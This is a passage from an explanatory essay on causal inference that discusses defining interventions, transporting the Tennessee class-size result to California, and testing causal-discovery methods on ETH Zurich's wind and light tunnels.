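| HDL rises by 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| LDL and HDL each rise by 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the circular interpretation, only the last action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. The modeller would say that the other two also changed how heart disease depends on cholesterol, so their results would not refute the model.

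One alternative is to count only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. The other variables must still depend on their direct causes, but not necessarily in the way the model specifies. Raising LDL by one unit then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the difference between 0.5 and 2 refutes the model, which the modeller can discover without having heard of LDL.

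We could also count an action as an intervention on a variable whenever it sets that variable as intended and changes the variable's old rule, whatever else it does. This definition is even stricter on models. The model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease fails as before, and reversing the arrow does not help. Raising LDL by half a unit raises the heart disease score by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5, but the reversed model predicts that total cholesterol rises by only 1/6. Because the two quantities are correlated, a graph containing only them needs an arrow one way or the other. Neither graph is a valid causal model under this interpretation, which seems right for total cholesterol in this example.

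Both interpretations can also lead us to reject a correct model. Suppose that A causes B and that Omar is clumsy. His second attempt fixed B at 5 and A at 1. Under the stricter interpretation, this counts as setting B to 5, so the change in A refutes Sofia's model. His first attempt gave A an average of 2 and a variance of 4, and B an average of 0 and a variance of 7. If only perfect interventions count, this was an intervention on A, after which Sofia's model predicts an average of 2 and a variance of 5 for B. Her model fails again, but only because Omar disturbed both quantities.

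A more forgiving approach is to count only the simplest action that would set the variable as intended. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine paying inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week to find out how smoking affects the heart. If the participants also took up hard exercise to compensate, the study would not isolate the effect of smoking. Researchers cannot ask them to keep everything else the same, because smokers take smoking breaks and carry lighters, and their hearts must be free to change. But smoking and taking up exercise is a more complicated action than smoking alone, which is a reason not to count it as an intervention on smoking.

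The difficulty is defining "simple". In another of their examples, a person can stand in one of three places on the left, two of which give a reward and one a penalty. A model based on random choices predicts that going left gives a reward two-thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest place, which gives the penalty, and the model is wrong.

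These alternatives all have drawbacks, but Sofia's mistake is easier to avoid than the theorem might suggest. She used the result of each attempt to decide what the attempt had been. If she had told Omar in advance which switch to press, his result could have been evidence against her claim. A drug trial's protocol similarly specifies the drug, dose and duration before anyone knows the outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues also think that successful science relies on such restrictions, often without stating them.

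If a prediction failed, either the model could be wrong or the switch could have done something unexpected. Researchers can investigate the switch separately, as they did when they measured the blood pressure of patients taking torcetrapib.

In a few systems, it is fairly clear what counts as an intervention. Researchers who study an artificial neural network can set the activity of one unit directly, and they know how the units are connected because the network's design specifies it. Jørgensen and colleagues regard such systems as exceptions. Intervening on a language model's honesty would raise much the same problem as intervening on cholesterol, because several training methods might increase honesty and each might also change other things.

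### Starting from actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with a set of elementary actions and using it to define the causal graph, whereas the usual approach starts with the graph and asks which actions are interventions. Under their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X while preserving the way Y depends on X, or leaves X unchanged and changes the way Y depends on X.

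They illustrate this with a track on which a child releases a ball, which rolls down a slope and passes two light sensors that measure its speed. An older child tends to release the ball from higher up, which changes the starting positions but not the speed that results from each position. Moving the sensors further along changes the measured speeds but not the starting positions. So position causes speed. To make speed look like the cause, someone would have to replace the child and move the sensors in exactly the right combination, which is not an elementary action.

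On this view, the direction of causation can depend on circumstances. An example is the relation between the total amount of food that the rabbits in a hutch eat and the amount each rabbit eats. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits changes only the total, while a drug that makes them hungrier changes both amounts, so the amount per rabbit is the cause. If food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while supplying more food changes both, so the total is the cause.

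The proposal gives a sensible answer about cholesterol. If raising LDL alone is an elementary action, total cholesterol is not a cause of heart disease, because that action changes both the total and the way heart disease depends on it. If the only available actions were diets that raised LDL and HDL equally, the total would count as a cause, and people could safely use it to predict the effects of those diets.

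But the proposal still requires deciding which actions are elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that their framework does not explain why some actions are more elementary than others. A small change to the list of elementary actions can greatly change the causal graph. In one of their examples, an urn contains numbered balls. Most of the actions exchange a ball for one with the next number up or down, and one further action adds or removes balls with the lowest number. If that action used balls with the highest number instead, every arrow in the graph would reverse.

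Jørgensen and colleagues also think the proposal is too strict. As they read it, each variable needs at least one action that changes its rule. But a doctor may be able to choose who receives a treatment without being able to change how patients respond to it. The way patients respond would then stay the same under every available action. This makes the model useful for choosing treatments, but its graph would not meet the proposal's requirement.

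### Whether agreed operations are enough

Another solution is to require two agreed operations for each variable, one for reading its value and one for setting it. For LDL, these might be a particular blood test and a particular drug at a particular dose. Once people have agreed on the operations, whether setting one variable changes another is an objective matter. Anyone who carries out the same operations should find the same probabilities, whatever they believe about causation.

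This would have stopped Sofia, because the operation for setting B would have been fixed before Omar began. It also makes Dawid's regimes much less mysterious, since it specifies which action puts a patient into each one. Unlike Janzing and Garrido Mejia's proposal, it does not require ranking actions by simplicity.

The agreement still needs a basis, because the findings depend on it. If people agree to raise total cholesterol with a drug that raises LDL, they will find that total cholesterol is dangerous, but if they agree on a drug that raises HDL, they will find, in the invented example, that total cholesterol protects the heart. Both findings would be objective, but a patient could not use either to predict the effect of a different drug. One could instead discuss only the effects of drugs and not those of cholesterol. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a similar option for a box whose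 dials respond to knobs on the front. A cautious person might discuss only what the knobs do, but they object that this gives up on understanding what happens inside the box.

Choosing the variables is also a judgement. Suppose a sensor turns on a sprinkler when it detects green grass. A gardener who judges colour by eye sprays the lawn with green dye, but the sprinkler stays off because the sensor responds to infrared light reflected by living leaves. The gardener concludes that green grass does not turn on the sprinkler, while the engineer who installed the sensor says that it does. A defender of agreed operations can answer that the gardener and the engineer were using "green" for two different variables, and that each claim is true once the variable is specified.

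That answer seems right, but it makes causal claims relative to a choice of variables, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference. The choice is not arbitrary, because experiments, not convention, showed that LDL is a better variable than total cholesterol. The effect of changing LDL on heart disease depends less on how someone changes it.

### Whether measurement has the same problem

People need conventions for ordinary measurement too. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask whether today's air temperature affects tomorrow's. "The temperature" could mean that of the air just around the thermometer or the average for the whole region. The two are nearly the same as long as nobody interferes, so a weather record need not distinguish them. But warming the whole region would make tomorrow warmer, whereas warming only the air around the thermometer with a hairdryer would not.

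So a vague variable is a problem for any science, and it would be unfair to count it against causal models alone. But causal claims can require more precision. In the thermometer example, a convention that is good enough for recording and predicting temperatures may be too loose for saying what would happen if someone changed them. Similarly, two doctors could agree about every total cholesterol reading they had ever taken and still mean different things by "raise it", and further readings would not reveal the disagreement.

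Deciding which actions to call interventions is therefore partly a convention, and a convention cannot be true or false. But people usually want to conclude that lowering LDL prevents heart disease, not just that one drug at one dose had a certain effect. That conclusion assumes that different ways of lowering LDL have similar effects, which trials of different drugs can test. Torcetrapib lowered LDL, but patients taking it had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, so each new drug has to be tested for its effect on heart disease as well as on LDL.

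## Smaller school classes: carrying an experimental result to a new place

Even when people agree on what an action is, its effect can differ from one place to another. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s showed that young children learned more in small classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year. Researchers still disagree about how much this helped pupils.

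### Tennessee's experiment

Project STAR ran from 1985 to 1989 in 79 schools. Within each school, researchers randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to small classes of 13–17, regular classes of 22–25, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. Von Hippel and Wagner, in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*, report that small classes raised reading and maths scores by 0.15–0.20 standard deviations, while aides made no difference. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Krueger (1997), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, found larger effects among minority pupils and those who received free school lunches.

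The kindergarten result is the most secure. Many pupils later left the schools and others joined, and *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) says this raises questions about the estimates for higher grades.

### California's smaller classes

At least 24 American states have required or encouraged smaller classes. Such laws were especially popular after STAR (Chingos 2012, *Class Size and Student Outcomes*). California's 1996 law paid districts $650 for each pupil in a class of 20 or fewer from kindergarten to third grade, where classes had averaged about 30.

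The planned reduction looked comparable to Tennessee's. Von Hippel and Wagner describe a formula that Gene Glass derived from earlier experiments:

gain in standard deviations = 0.45 × ln(old class size / new class size).

This predicts a gain of 0.19 for cutting classes from 23 students to 15, and 0.18 for cutting them from 30 to 20. But STAR did not test classes of 20, so California relied either on a curve fitted to other studies or on a guess that 20 was small enough.

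*What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, eds., 2002), the state's official evaluation, was inconclusive. In 1998, third-graders in smaller classes scored slightly higher than similar pupils in larger ones. But other reforms were under way, and soon hardly any large classes were left for comparison. California also had no statewide test results from before the programme. An inconclusive evaluation does not show that the programme had no effect, although people often describe the programme as a failure.

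Jepsen and Rivkin dealt with some of these problems by comparing grades within schools. Suppose a school made its third-grade classes smaller one year, when its second-grade classes were already small. A new head teacher or a change in the neighbourhood would probably affect both grades, so they could check whether third-grade scores improved relative to second-grade scores. They found that ten fewer pupils per class raised average scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. These are standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores, so the gains would be even smaller in the units used for STAR.

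The programme also changed who taught the pupils. Bohrnstedt and Stecher report that the number of teachers in these grades rose from 62,226 to 91,112 in three years, and the share without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% by the second year. Most of those teachers worked in schools with the most disadvantaged pupils. Jepsen and Rivkin found that having a first-year teacher, rather than one with at least two years' experience, lowered scores by 0.10 in maths and 0.07 in reading, which roughly cancelled the gain from moving into a smaller class.

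Across the state, the new and underqualified teachers seem to have offset only part of the benefit of smaller classes, although von Hippel and Wagner say they cancelled it. The additional posts made up 32% of the total after three years. Even if first-year teachers had filled all of them, the average loss in maths would have been about 0.03, compared with a gain of 0.10. The loss was probably larger in schools that hired many new teachers, and Jepsen and Rivkin think it was concentrated in the programme's early years.

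Results also varied within California. An earlier study by Jepsen and Rivkin for the Public Policy Institute of California found that pupils in Los Angeles gained little, while those in the next five largest districts gained more than the state as a whole.

Smaller classes may also have changed which children attended public schools, and this can raise the average score even if no child learns more. In *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020) estimate that smaller classes had a large direct effect on scores, and that pupils who switched from private schools raised scores even more.

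### From "it worked" to "it will work here"

Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, distinguish the claims "It worked", "It works" and "It will work here". A trial can show that a policy worked for the people in it. A school board wants to know whether the policy will work in its own schools. Joyce and Cartwright think it is unrealistic to answer that question by first establishing that the policy works in general.

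Cartwright argues that a trial by itself estimates only an average effect among the people studied. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, she explains that causes need *support factors*, as striking a match produces a flame only if there is oxygen. The size of a treatment's effect on each person depends on that person's support factors. To expect the same average effect elsewhere, we need to know that the treatment can play the same causal role there and that the support factors have the same average influence.

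Orderly behaviour may matter in this way for class size. The economist Edward Lazear proposed in 2001 that the benefit of a smaller class depends on how often pupils disrupt it. In a simple version of his model, each pupil behaves well at any given moment with probability p, independently of the others, and one disruption stops the lesson. A class of n pupils can then learn for a fraction pⁿ of the time.

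| Chance that a pupil is behaving well | Learning time, 25 pupils | Learning time, 15 pupils | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1 point |

A trial in the less orderly school would find a large benefit that smaller classes would not bring to the other school. *Class Size, Student Disruption, and Academic Achievement* (2025) reports some evidence for this among high-school pupils. Larger classes lowered scores in disruptive settings but not in calm ones, although the effects were small.

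A trial that reports results for different kinds of pupils can provide part of the knowledge needed to carry its results elsewhere. If poor children benefit more from smaller classes, as they did in STAR, the proportion of poor children in the new place is relevant to predicting the effect there. Cartwright says that trials "go no way toward providing" this knowledge, which is true of a trial that reports only a single average.

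### Reweighting the result

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to use such information. Let x be the class size, y the outcome and z the type of pupil, and let an asterisk mark probabilities in the new place. Their transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where the sum is over all types of pupil. The first term on the right comes from the trial, and the second is the share of each type in the new place.

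Suppose a trial in one state finds these pass rates on a reading test:

| | Large class | Small class | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor pupils | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Other pupils | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

If half of the pupils in the trial are poor, the average gain is 7 points. In a second state, 80% of pupils are poor. The formula predicts a pass rate there of 56% in large classes (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%) and 64.8% in small ones (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 84%), a gain of 8.8 points.

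This is correct only if each type of pupil responds the same way in both states. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with extra nodes for possible differences between the two places. Here an extra node would point to poverty, because the states differ in how many pupils are poor. No extra node would point to test results, which represents the assumption that the same mechanism produces them in both states.

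The choice of z also requires causal knowledge. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result to New York. They have measured people's language skills, which are related to age. Age affects the outcome, but language skills do not. If the cities differ in language skills only because New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If they differ because New Yorkers are older or younger, the result may need reweighting. The measurements could look the same in both cases, so researchers cannot choose the right formula from them alone.

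### When a policy changes the mechanism

Now suppose all the teachers in the first state's trial were experienced, but the second state has to hire many new ones to make its classes smaller. New teachers teach half of the small classes for poor pupils and a tenth of those for other pupils. Having a new teacher lowers a pupil's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

| Second state | Large class | Small class, predicted | Small class, actual |
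|---|---|---|---|
| Poor pupils | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Other pupils | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| All pupils | 56% | 64.8% | 56.4% |

The true gain is 0.4 points, not 8.8. The pass rates from the trial do not describe small classes in the second state, even though the arithmetic was right and the trial may have been perfect. A larger trial would not have fixed this, because it would only have estimated the same rates more precisely.

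Changing the size of every class is a different intervention from changing the size of one. The trial replaced the rule that set class size and barely affected the supply of teachers, but the statewide policy also changed who became a teacher. The policy also violates Neyman's assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome, because a school that hires an experienced teacher may leave another school without one.

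We can correct the prediction by adding the teacher's experience, t, to the formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, t) × P\*(t | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where the sum is now over types of pupil and levels of experience, and x is the statewide policy. Poor pupils in small classes pass 60% of the time with experienced teachers and 40% with new ones, so half of each gives the correct 50%. But researchers would need to know how well pupils do with new teachers, with no hidden common cause distorting that comparison. They would also have to forecast how many new teachers the policy would bring in, which a small trial cannot show.

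Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, argues that California's policymakers should have been able to foresee this. He distinguishes obstacles that already exist in a population from those that a policy creates. For example, patients may forget to take their antibiotics with or without a new health programme, whereas resistant bacteria result from widespread antibiotic use. Thompson thinks the second kind should be easier to predict, because policymakers know what their policy will involve.

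Arithmetic supports him in this case. Bohrnstedt and Stecher give California's original average class size as 29. Teaching the same children in classes of 20 requires 45% more teachers (29/20 = 1.45), and the actual increase was 46%. Asking where the new teachers would come from did not require another experiment, although predicting how well they would teach was harder.

### Whether a shared mechanism is a leap of faith

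Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method takes knowledge of shared mechanisms as given, and that this demands more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one place. Their formula makes the assumption that a mechanism is shared explicit enough for people to look for evidence about it, but does not justify the assumption.

Some of that evidence can come from the steps between cause and effect. If small classes help because teachers can pay more attention to each child, researchers can check whether teachers in the new place do so. Bohrnstedt and Stecher found that California teachers of smaller third-grade classes reported giving more individual attention and having fewer behaviour problems. This suggests part of the mechanism carried over, though the evidence on test scores was inconclusive.

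Trials in several places can test more directly whether each type of pupil responds in the same way everywhere. If so, the trials should find the same effect within each type, apart from chance. If they don't, something relevant differs between the places, though it may be unclear what. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, imagine a trial in which postcards threatening penalties increase attendance for jury service in one Californian county. The same postcards have no effect in a richer county next door, and the researchers running the trial conclude that wealth makes people ignore the threat. But the two counties differ in many ways, so testing that explanation would require trials in other rich and poor counties.

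Repeated trials can also support a conclusion about the direction of an effect without establishing its size. Eva Vivalt's AidGrade database includes 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when families receive payments on conditions such as sending their children to school. Twenty-five are positive, but the estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Someone planning such a programme in another country has good reason to expect attendance to rise, but much less reason to expect it to rise by the average amount.

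Later class-size reductions also had mixed results. Fajeau, Grenet and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Efficiency of Reducing Class Size*, estimate that splitting classes in disadvantaged French primary schools pays for itself in the long run. Florida also reduced class sizes substantially, but von Hippel and Wagner say that scores did not rise and that inexperienced teachers do not seem to have been the reason. If they are right, the explanation for California's results does not account for every disappointing result, and a planner who had solved the teacher supply problem could still have missed something else.

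Tennessee's own follow-up should have been the easiest case for reproducing STAR's effect. From 1989, the state gave its 17 poorest districts money to reduce average class sizes to 15. Von Hippel and Wagner found no evidence that scores rose, but also no clear evidence that classes became smaller. These findings are a warning about implementing policies, but they provide little evidence about whether STAR's effect would have carried over, because the districts may never have made the change that STAR tested.

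More trials like STAR would not have tested the assumption that failed in California. Researchers could have repeated the experiment in every state and found the same benefit each time, because none of those trials would have needed enough teachers to cause a shortage. Randomly assigning whole districts to smaller classes would be a better test, but neighbouring districts hire from the same pool of teachers. Comparing separate regions would largely avoid this problem, but there are few regions to compare and they differ in many other ways.

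Eventually, people have to act in a place where nobody has tested the whole policy. They can make the policy's first years a test by measuring pupils' scores beforehand and choosing at random which districts start early. Even a successful start would not answer Hume's question of why later years should be similar. But before a state's officials reduce class sizes, they can investigate the more specific question of whether enough good teachers will apply for the new jobs there.

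## The causal chambers: machines whose causes are known

School officials cannot check their assumptions against the true causal graph of a school district. Researchers at ETH Zurich can do something close to this with two machines they built, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel that run experiments under computer control. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes the tunnels, which were built to test statistical methods on real data. They are also well suited to examining modularity (one mechanism can change without changing the others) and faithfulness (no independence in the data comes from influences that happen to cancel).

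### Two tunnels and a coin

The wind tunnel has an intake fan, an exhaust fan and a hatch that opens to the outside. Barometers measure the air pressure and a microphone picks up the noise. The light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue settings, two rotating polarising filters, and light sensors before, between and after the filters. The computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, and the rest are sensor readings.

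Physics gives good reasons to expect most of the arrows. By Malus's law, for example, the intensity of the light that passes through two ideal polarizing filters is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles. Filters at 60° to each other pass a quarter as much light as aligned ones, and filters at 90° pass none.

Gamella and colleagues also tested every arrow by experiment. To check whether the intake fan affects the pressure, they chose two settings of the whole machine that differed only in the fan's power. The computer assigned each measurement to one of the settings at random, as a randomised trial assigns patients to treatments. It then applied the setting, waited a fixed time and recorded the pressure. They compared the two sets of readings with a statistical test.

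In the basic versions of the tunnels, all 57 of the light tunnel's arrows passed with P values below 10⁻¹¹, and 41 of the wind tunnel's 42 passed with P values below 0.0001. The exception was the effect of the exhaust fan on the pressure at the intake (P = 0.082). The researchers had collected those data on a windy day, when the outdoor pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan changed the reading by only a few pascals. Another test of the same data gave P = 0.029, but running a second test after the first has failed makes a low P value easier to get. The physics of moving air is a better reason to keep this arrow.

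The comparison assumes that earlier settings do not affect later readings, and that the machine responds to a setting the same way each time. Weather changes violate the second assumption for the barometers, though they matter less if the readings are close together in time.

### What an arrow means

An arrow from X to Y means that, for at least one setting of everything else, changing X alone changes later readings of Y. If X is a sensor reading, "changing X" means overwriting the recorded number. The researchers specify these operations in advance, so, unlike Sofia in the dialogue about A and B, they cannot use the result to decide which intervention took place.

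A fan's speed affects the pressure, but under this definition the graph has no arrow from *measured* speed to pressure, because overwriting the speed reading in the computer does not change the fan's actual speed. The fan's power setting has arrows to both readings.

A missing arrow is much weaker evidence than an arrow. Researchers can establish an effect with one pair of settings, but to rule one out they would have to try every pair and take enough readings to detect an effect of any size. On the windy day they almost missed an effect they had reason to expect. The graph also has no node for the weather, which affects all the barometers. Gamella and colleagues therefore warn that two variables without an arrow between them may still be causally related.

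### Whether the mechanisms are separate

The two fans share a power supply, so increasing the power of one slightly changes the current that the other draws. If the graph left out this effect, modularity would seem to fail, because changing one fan's power would alter the rule for the other's current. Adding an arrow from the first fan's power to the second fan's current solves the problem, since the rule then includes the power of both fans and stays the same. But people can add the arrow only if they know about the connection.

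Elsewhere, the designers worked to keep the mechanisms separate. Each light sensor has two small lamps beside it that come on only while that sensor is taking a reading, so they do not disturb the other sensors. The barometers can average one, two, four or eight readings, but the computer always takes eight and discards any it doesn't need, so the number averaged does not affect the timing of the measurements. The mechanisms in the tunnels are modular partly because the designers made them so. Nobody had done similar work in California, where reducing class sizes also changed who taught the classes.

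According to *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, this kind of stability means that the probabilities of a variable given its direct causes are the same whether people observe those causes or set them. In a related test, Gamella and colleagues used 100 measurements to fit several linear formulas for predicting the first infrared sensor's reading. They then changed the lamp's colours, the angle of a filter and the exposure times of other sensors.

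The formula that used only the three colour settings, which are causes of the reading, was the most stable. Formulas that also used other sensors were more accurate at first but did worse after changes that affected those sensors. Suppose that sensors A and B both read about 100. B's reading is a good guide to A's, and may reflect small flickers of the lamp that the colour settings miss. If someone doubles B's exposure time, B reads about 200, so a formula that sets A equal to B is wrong by about 100, while a formula based on the colour settings is unaffected.

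Even tiny changes can cause a predictor that ignores causes to fail. A neural network learned to estimate the hatch's position from how the pressure changed after a burst from the intake fan. It failed when the barometer averaged eight readings instead of four, although the pressure curves looked almost identical.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove more generally that an agent, meaning any system that makes decisions, must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when conditions change in a wide range of ways. This holds however the agent was trained. In the proof, we tell the agent how conditions have changed and vary the change gradually, and the points at which its best decision switches reveal the probabilities in the model. But the theorem assumes that the environment has a causal graph, and it treats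 the changes in conditions as interventions on that graph. It therefore gives us a reason to think that agents in such an environment need causal knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the world has a causal structure.

### When a controller hides an effect

The wind tunnel can also run with a controller that holds the pressure inside constant. The controller gives more power to the intake fan when the pressure is too low and to the exhaust fan when it is too high. The adjustment depends partly on the sum of past errors, which keeps growing while the pressure stays too low, so the controller increases the adjustment until the error disappears.

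Suppose opening the hatch would lower the pressure by 10 pascals, and the controller speeds up the intake fan enough to raise it by 10. The pressure is then the same whether the hatch is open or closed. Someone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude from the record that neither the hatch nor the fan affects the pressure. If the experimenter overrode the controller and fixed the power of the fans, opening the hatch would lower the pressure by 10 pascals.

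A real controller is imperfect, but this may not help much. Suppose outside disturbances have a standard deviation of 10 pascals, the fan cancels 99.9% of each one, and the barometer's own noise has a standard deviation of 1 pascal. The remaining disturbance has a standard deviation of only 0.01 pascals, and the correlation between the fan's push and the measured pressure is about −0.01. A correlation that small would take roughly 40,000 readings to become statistically significant. It also has the wrong sign, since the fan raises the pressure but pushes hardest when the pressure is slightly low.

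The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. This is a good argument unless something adjusts the influences so that they cancel, as a controller does. A thermostat does this to keep a house's temperature steady, and the human body does it to regulate its own. Faithfulness is therefore a substantive assumption, and it is least safe where a mechanism keeps a variable steady. People can test it by disabling that mechanism.

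### What algorithms found in the tunnels

Many algorithms that learn causal graphs look for independences. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, an introductory essay, illustrates this with an invented survey of 422,742 people. In the survey, overweight people and internet users both exercise less, but the share of people who use the internet is about 14% among both those who are overweight and those who are not. The essay concludes that weight and internet use each affect exercise and that exercise affects neither.

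The exact figures are 13.8% and 14.1%. In a survey of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. An algorithm using the usual 5% threshold would therefore treat weight and internet use as correlated and reject the essay's graph, while one using a 1% threshold would accept it. With real data, someone has to choose how small a correlation to treat as zero.

Gamella and colleagues tried one algorithm on 10,000 light-tunnel measurements taken without changing the way the machine ran. They gave another algorithm the same data plus 1,000 measurements from each of several interventions. Both found the strong effects of the lamp's colours on the light sensors but struggled with the filters and the small lamps.

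Malus's law explains part of the difficulty. Suppose the angle between the filters is −60°, 0° or 60° equally often. The filters then let through 25%, 100% or 25% of the maximum light, respectively. Brightness rises and then falls as the angle increases, so the correlation between them is zero, even though the angle completely determines the brightness. Faithfulness still holds, because the two variables are dependent. But both algorithms relied on methods designed for straight-line relationships, which can miss a dependence of this shape.

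A third algorithm, designed for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing on such data from the wind tunnel. The result for the algorithm that used interventions was somewhat better than a user could expect, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the one that best matched the known graph. A user who did not know the graph could not choose the settings this way.

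More recent tests have had mixed results. In *CausalArena (2026)*, the GIES algorithm used both observational and interventional data and found 72% of the light tunnel's arrows, but 58% of the arrows it reported were not in the graph. A few of those might be real effects that nobody has confirmed. *CDFM (2026)* reports strong performance on the light tunnel by a model trained entirely on artificial causal systems. That training presumably built in assumptions about what causal mechanisms look like, since by the causal hierarchy theorem observations alone would almost never have been enough.

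Researchers could test these methods more often by checking how well they predict the results of interventions. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 papers on learning causal graphs. Only 7.5% of the studies with real-world data tested such predictions. Even when the data included interventions, 89% of studies did not use them for this.

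### Finding the causes in a picture

All these algorithms start with a list of variables. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables as well, for example by working out from photographs that a scene contains a lamp and two filters. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three such methods on the light tunnel. Each method had to recover five inputs: the three colours and the two filter angles. They chose the inputs to fit each method's assumptions, so that only the process that turned inputs into images and sensor readings might violate them. They also ran the methods on simulated data without the real machine's noise.

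| Method | Score (1 is perfect) | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | Average correlation with the true inputs | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| CITRIS | Variation in the inputs that the matching learned variables explain | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The third method compared different sets of measurements to find the inputs they shared. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, which was the only success on real data. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly.

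The images contained the necessary information, because an ordinary network could recover all five inputs when trained on the right answers. Contrastive learning did well on the simulation, so noise in the real machine probably explains its failure there. CITRIS did badly on both, so noise cannot be the main reason it failed. Gamella, Bing and Runge could not rule out problems with the design of the networks or too little data. They point out that success in such a simple machine would not have guaranteed success elsewhere, so the test is most informative when a method fails.

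### Whether simplicity favours the true graph

The algorithm that used only the 10,000 undisturbed measurements scores each graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. This score makes precise an argument in *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* that simplicity favours the sensible graph over its rival. In the sensible graph, rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. The rival graph starts with wet pavement.

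| Variable | Numbers in the sensible graph | Numbers in the rival graph |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 4 (depends on wetness and the sprinkler) |
| Sprinkler | 1 | 2 (depends on wetness) |
| Wet pavement | 4 (depends on rain and the sprinkler) | 1 |
| Slippery pavement | 2 (depends on wetness) | 2 (depends on wetness) |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

Both graphs fit the table equally well, but the sensible one has one fewer parameter. The usual penalty for an extra parameter is roughly a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations. If the two graphs were equally probable beforehand, 140,000 days of data would make the sensible one about 370 times as probable as its rival.

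The sensible graph needs one fewer number than its rival because rain and the sprinkler are independent. The rival can also produce this independence, but only if its nine numbers balance exactly. Preferring the simpler graph therefore means assuming that they don't, much as faithfulness does. This assumption fails in the wind tunnel when the controller is on, because the simplest graph that fits the data omits the arrow from the hatch to the pressure.

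A similar reply applies to the camping example, in which the nine-number graph is the true one. If camping really made people both swim and feel tired, swimming and tiredness would normally go together, so more data would not match the original table. This is usually right, but influences can also balance out without a controller. Suppose someone who often swims on camping trips also camps every 4 July at a place with no lake. The date then correlates with camping but perhaps not with swimming, as we would expect if swimming caused camping. Simplicity is some evidence about the direction of causation, but it is only as reliable as the assumption that no such balance exists.

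### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to identify a whole graph. They assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data. With N variables, the worst case requires N − 1 experiments if each randomises a single variable, but only log₂(N) + 1 (rounded down) if each can randomise any number of variables independently.

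| Variables | Randomising one at a time | Randomising any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 32 | 31 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

We can label eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. One experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, another randomises those whose second digit is 1, and a third randomises those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other. If they remain correlated whatever other variables we take into account, the randomised one directly affects the other. Variable 111 is randomised in all three experiments, which would hide any arrow pointing to it, so a fourth experiment observes the system without interfering.

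When variables have hidden common causes, experiments that intervene on only one variable at a time may not reveal how the variables affect each other. For example, if x affects y, y affects z, and something hidden affects all three, these experiments may not show whether x also affects z directly.

| Experiment | Why x and z may correlate without a direct arrow |
|---|---|
| Observe only | Through y and through the hidden cause |
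| Randomise x | Through y |
| Randomise y | Through the hidden cause |
| Randomise x and y together | No reason, so a correlation means a direct arrow |

When someone randomises x, comparing only cases with the same y does not remove the correlation between x and z, because the hidden cause affects both y and z. If y is high although x is low, for example, the hidden cause has probably raised y. Randomising z does not help, because z then no longer depends on x. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding (2012)* explains that the pattern of independences here may be the same with and without the direct arrow from x to z in every experiment that randomises one variable. Assuming that all the effects are linear can settle the question. If one unit of x adds 2 to y and one unit of y adds 3 to z, the route through y adds 6 to z. If randomising x shows a total effect of 7, the direct effect must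 be 1.

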